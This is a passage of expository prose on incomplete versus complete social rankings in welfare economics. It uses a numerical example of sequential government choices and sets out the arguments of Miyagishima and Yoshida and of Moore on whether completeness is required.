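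However, a government that treats unranked options as open to choice can make a series of choices that leaves someone worse off and no one better off. With a range from 1 to 10, it could move from (10, 41) to (8, 52), since neither ranks above the other, and later from (8, 52) to (10, 40) for the same reason. Bob would end up one unit poorer and Ann no better off. A complete ranking prevents this. So does a rule against choosing anything worse than an option the government has already passed over, but later governments would have to remember and respect what earlier ones rejected.

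The argument against requiring a complete ranking is that it can give a precise answer where people disagree. Miyagishima and Yoshida consider completeness too demanding for problems such as pandemics and the global environment, where countries differ over how much inequality matters but may still agree that some responses are better than others. A complete ranking based on one country's parameter for inequality would give the others a reason to reject even the conclusions they share.

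Moore defends complete rankings by arguing that an index with an adjustable parameter lets people see how their values change the result. An analyst can also show this by reporting a threshold, for example that the trade reform is better than the status quo as long as a unit for Ann is worth less than six units for Bob.
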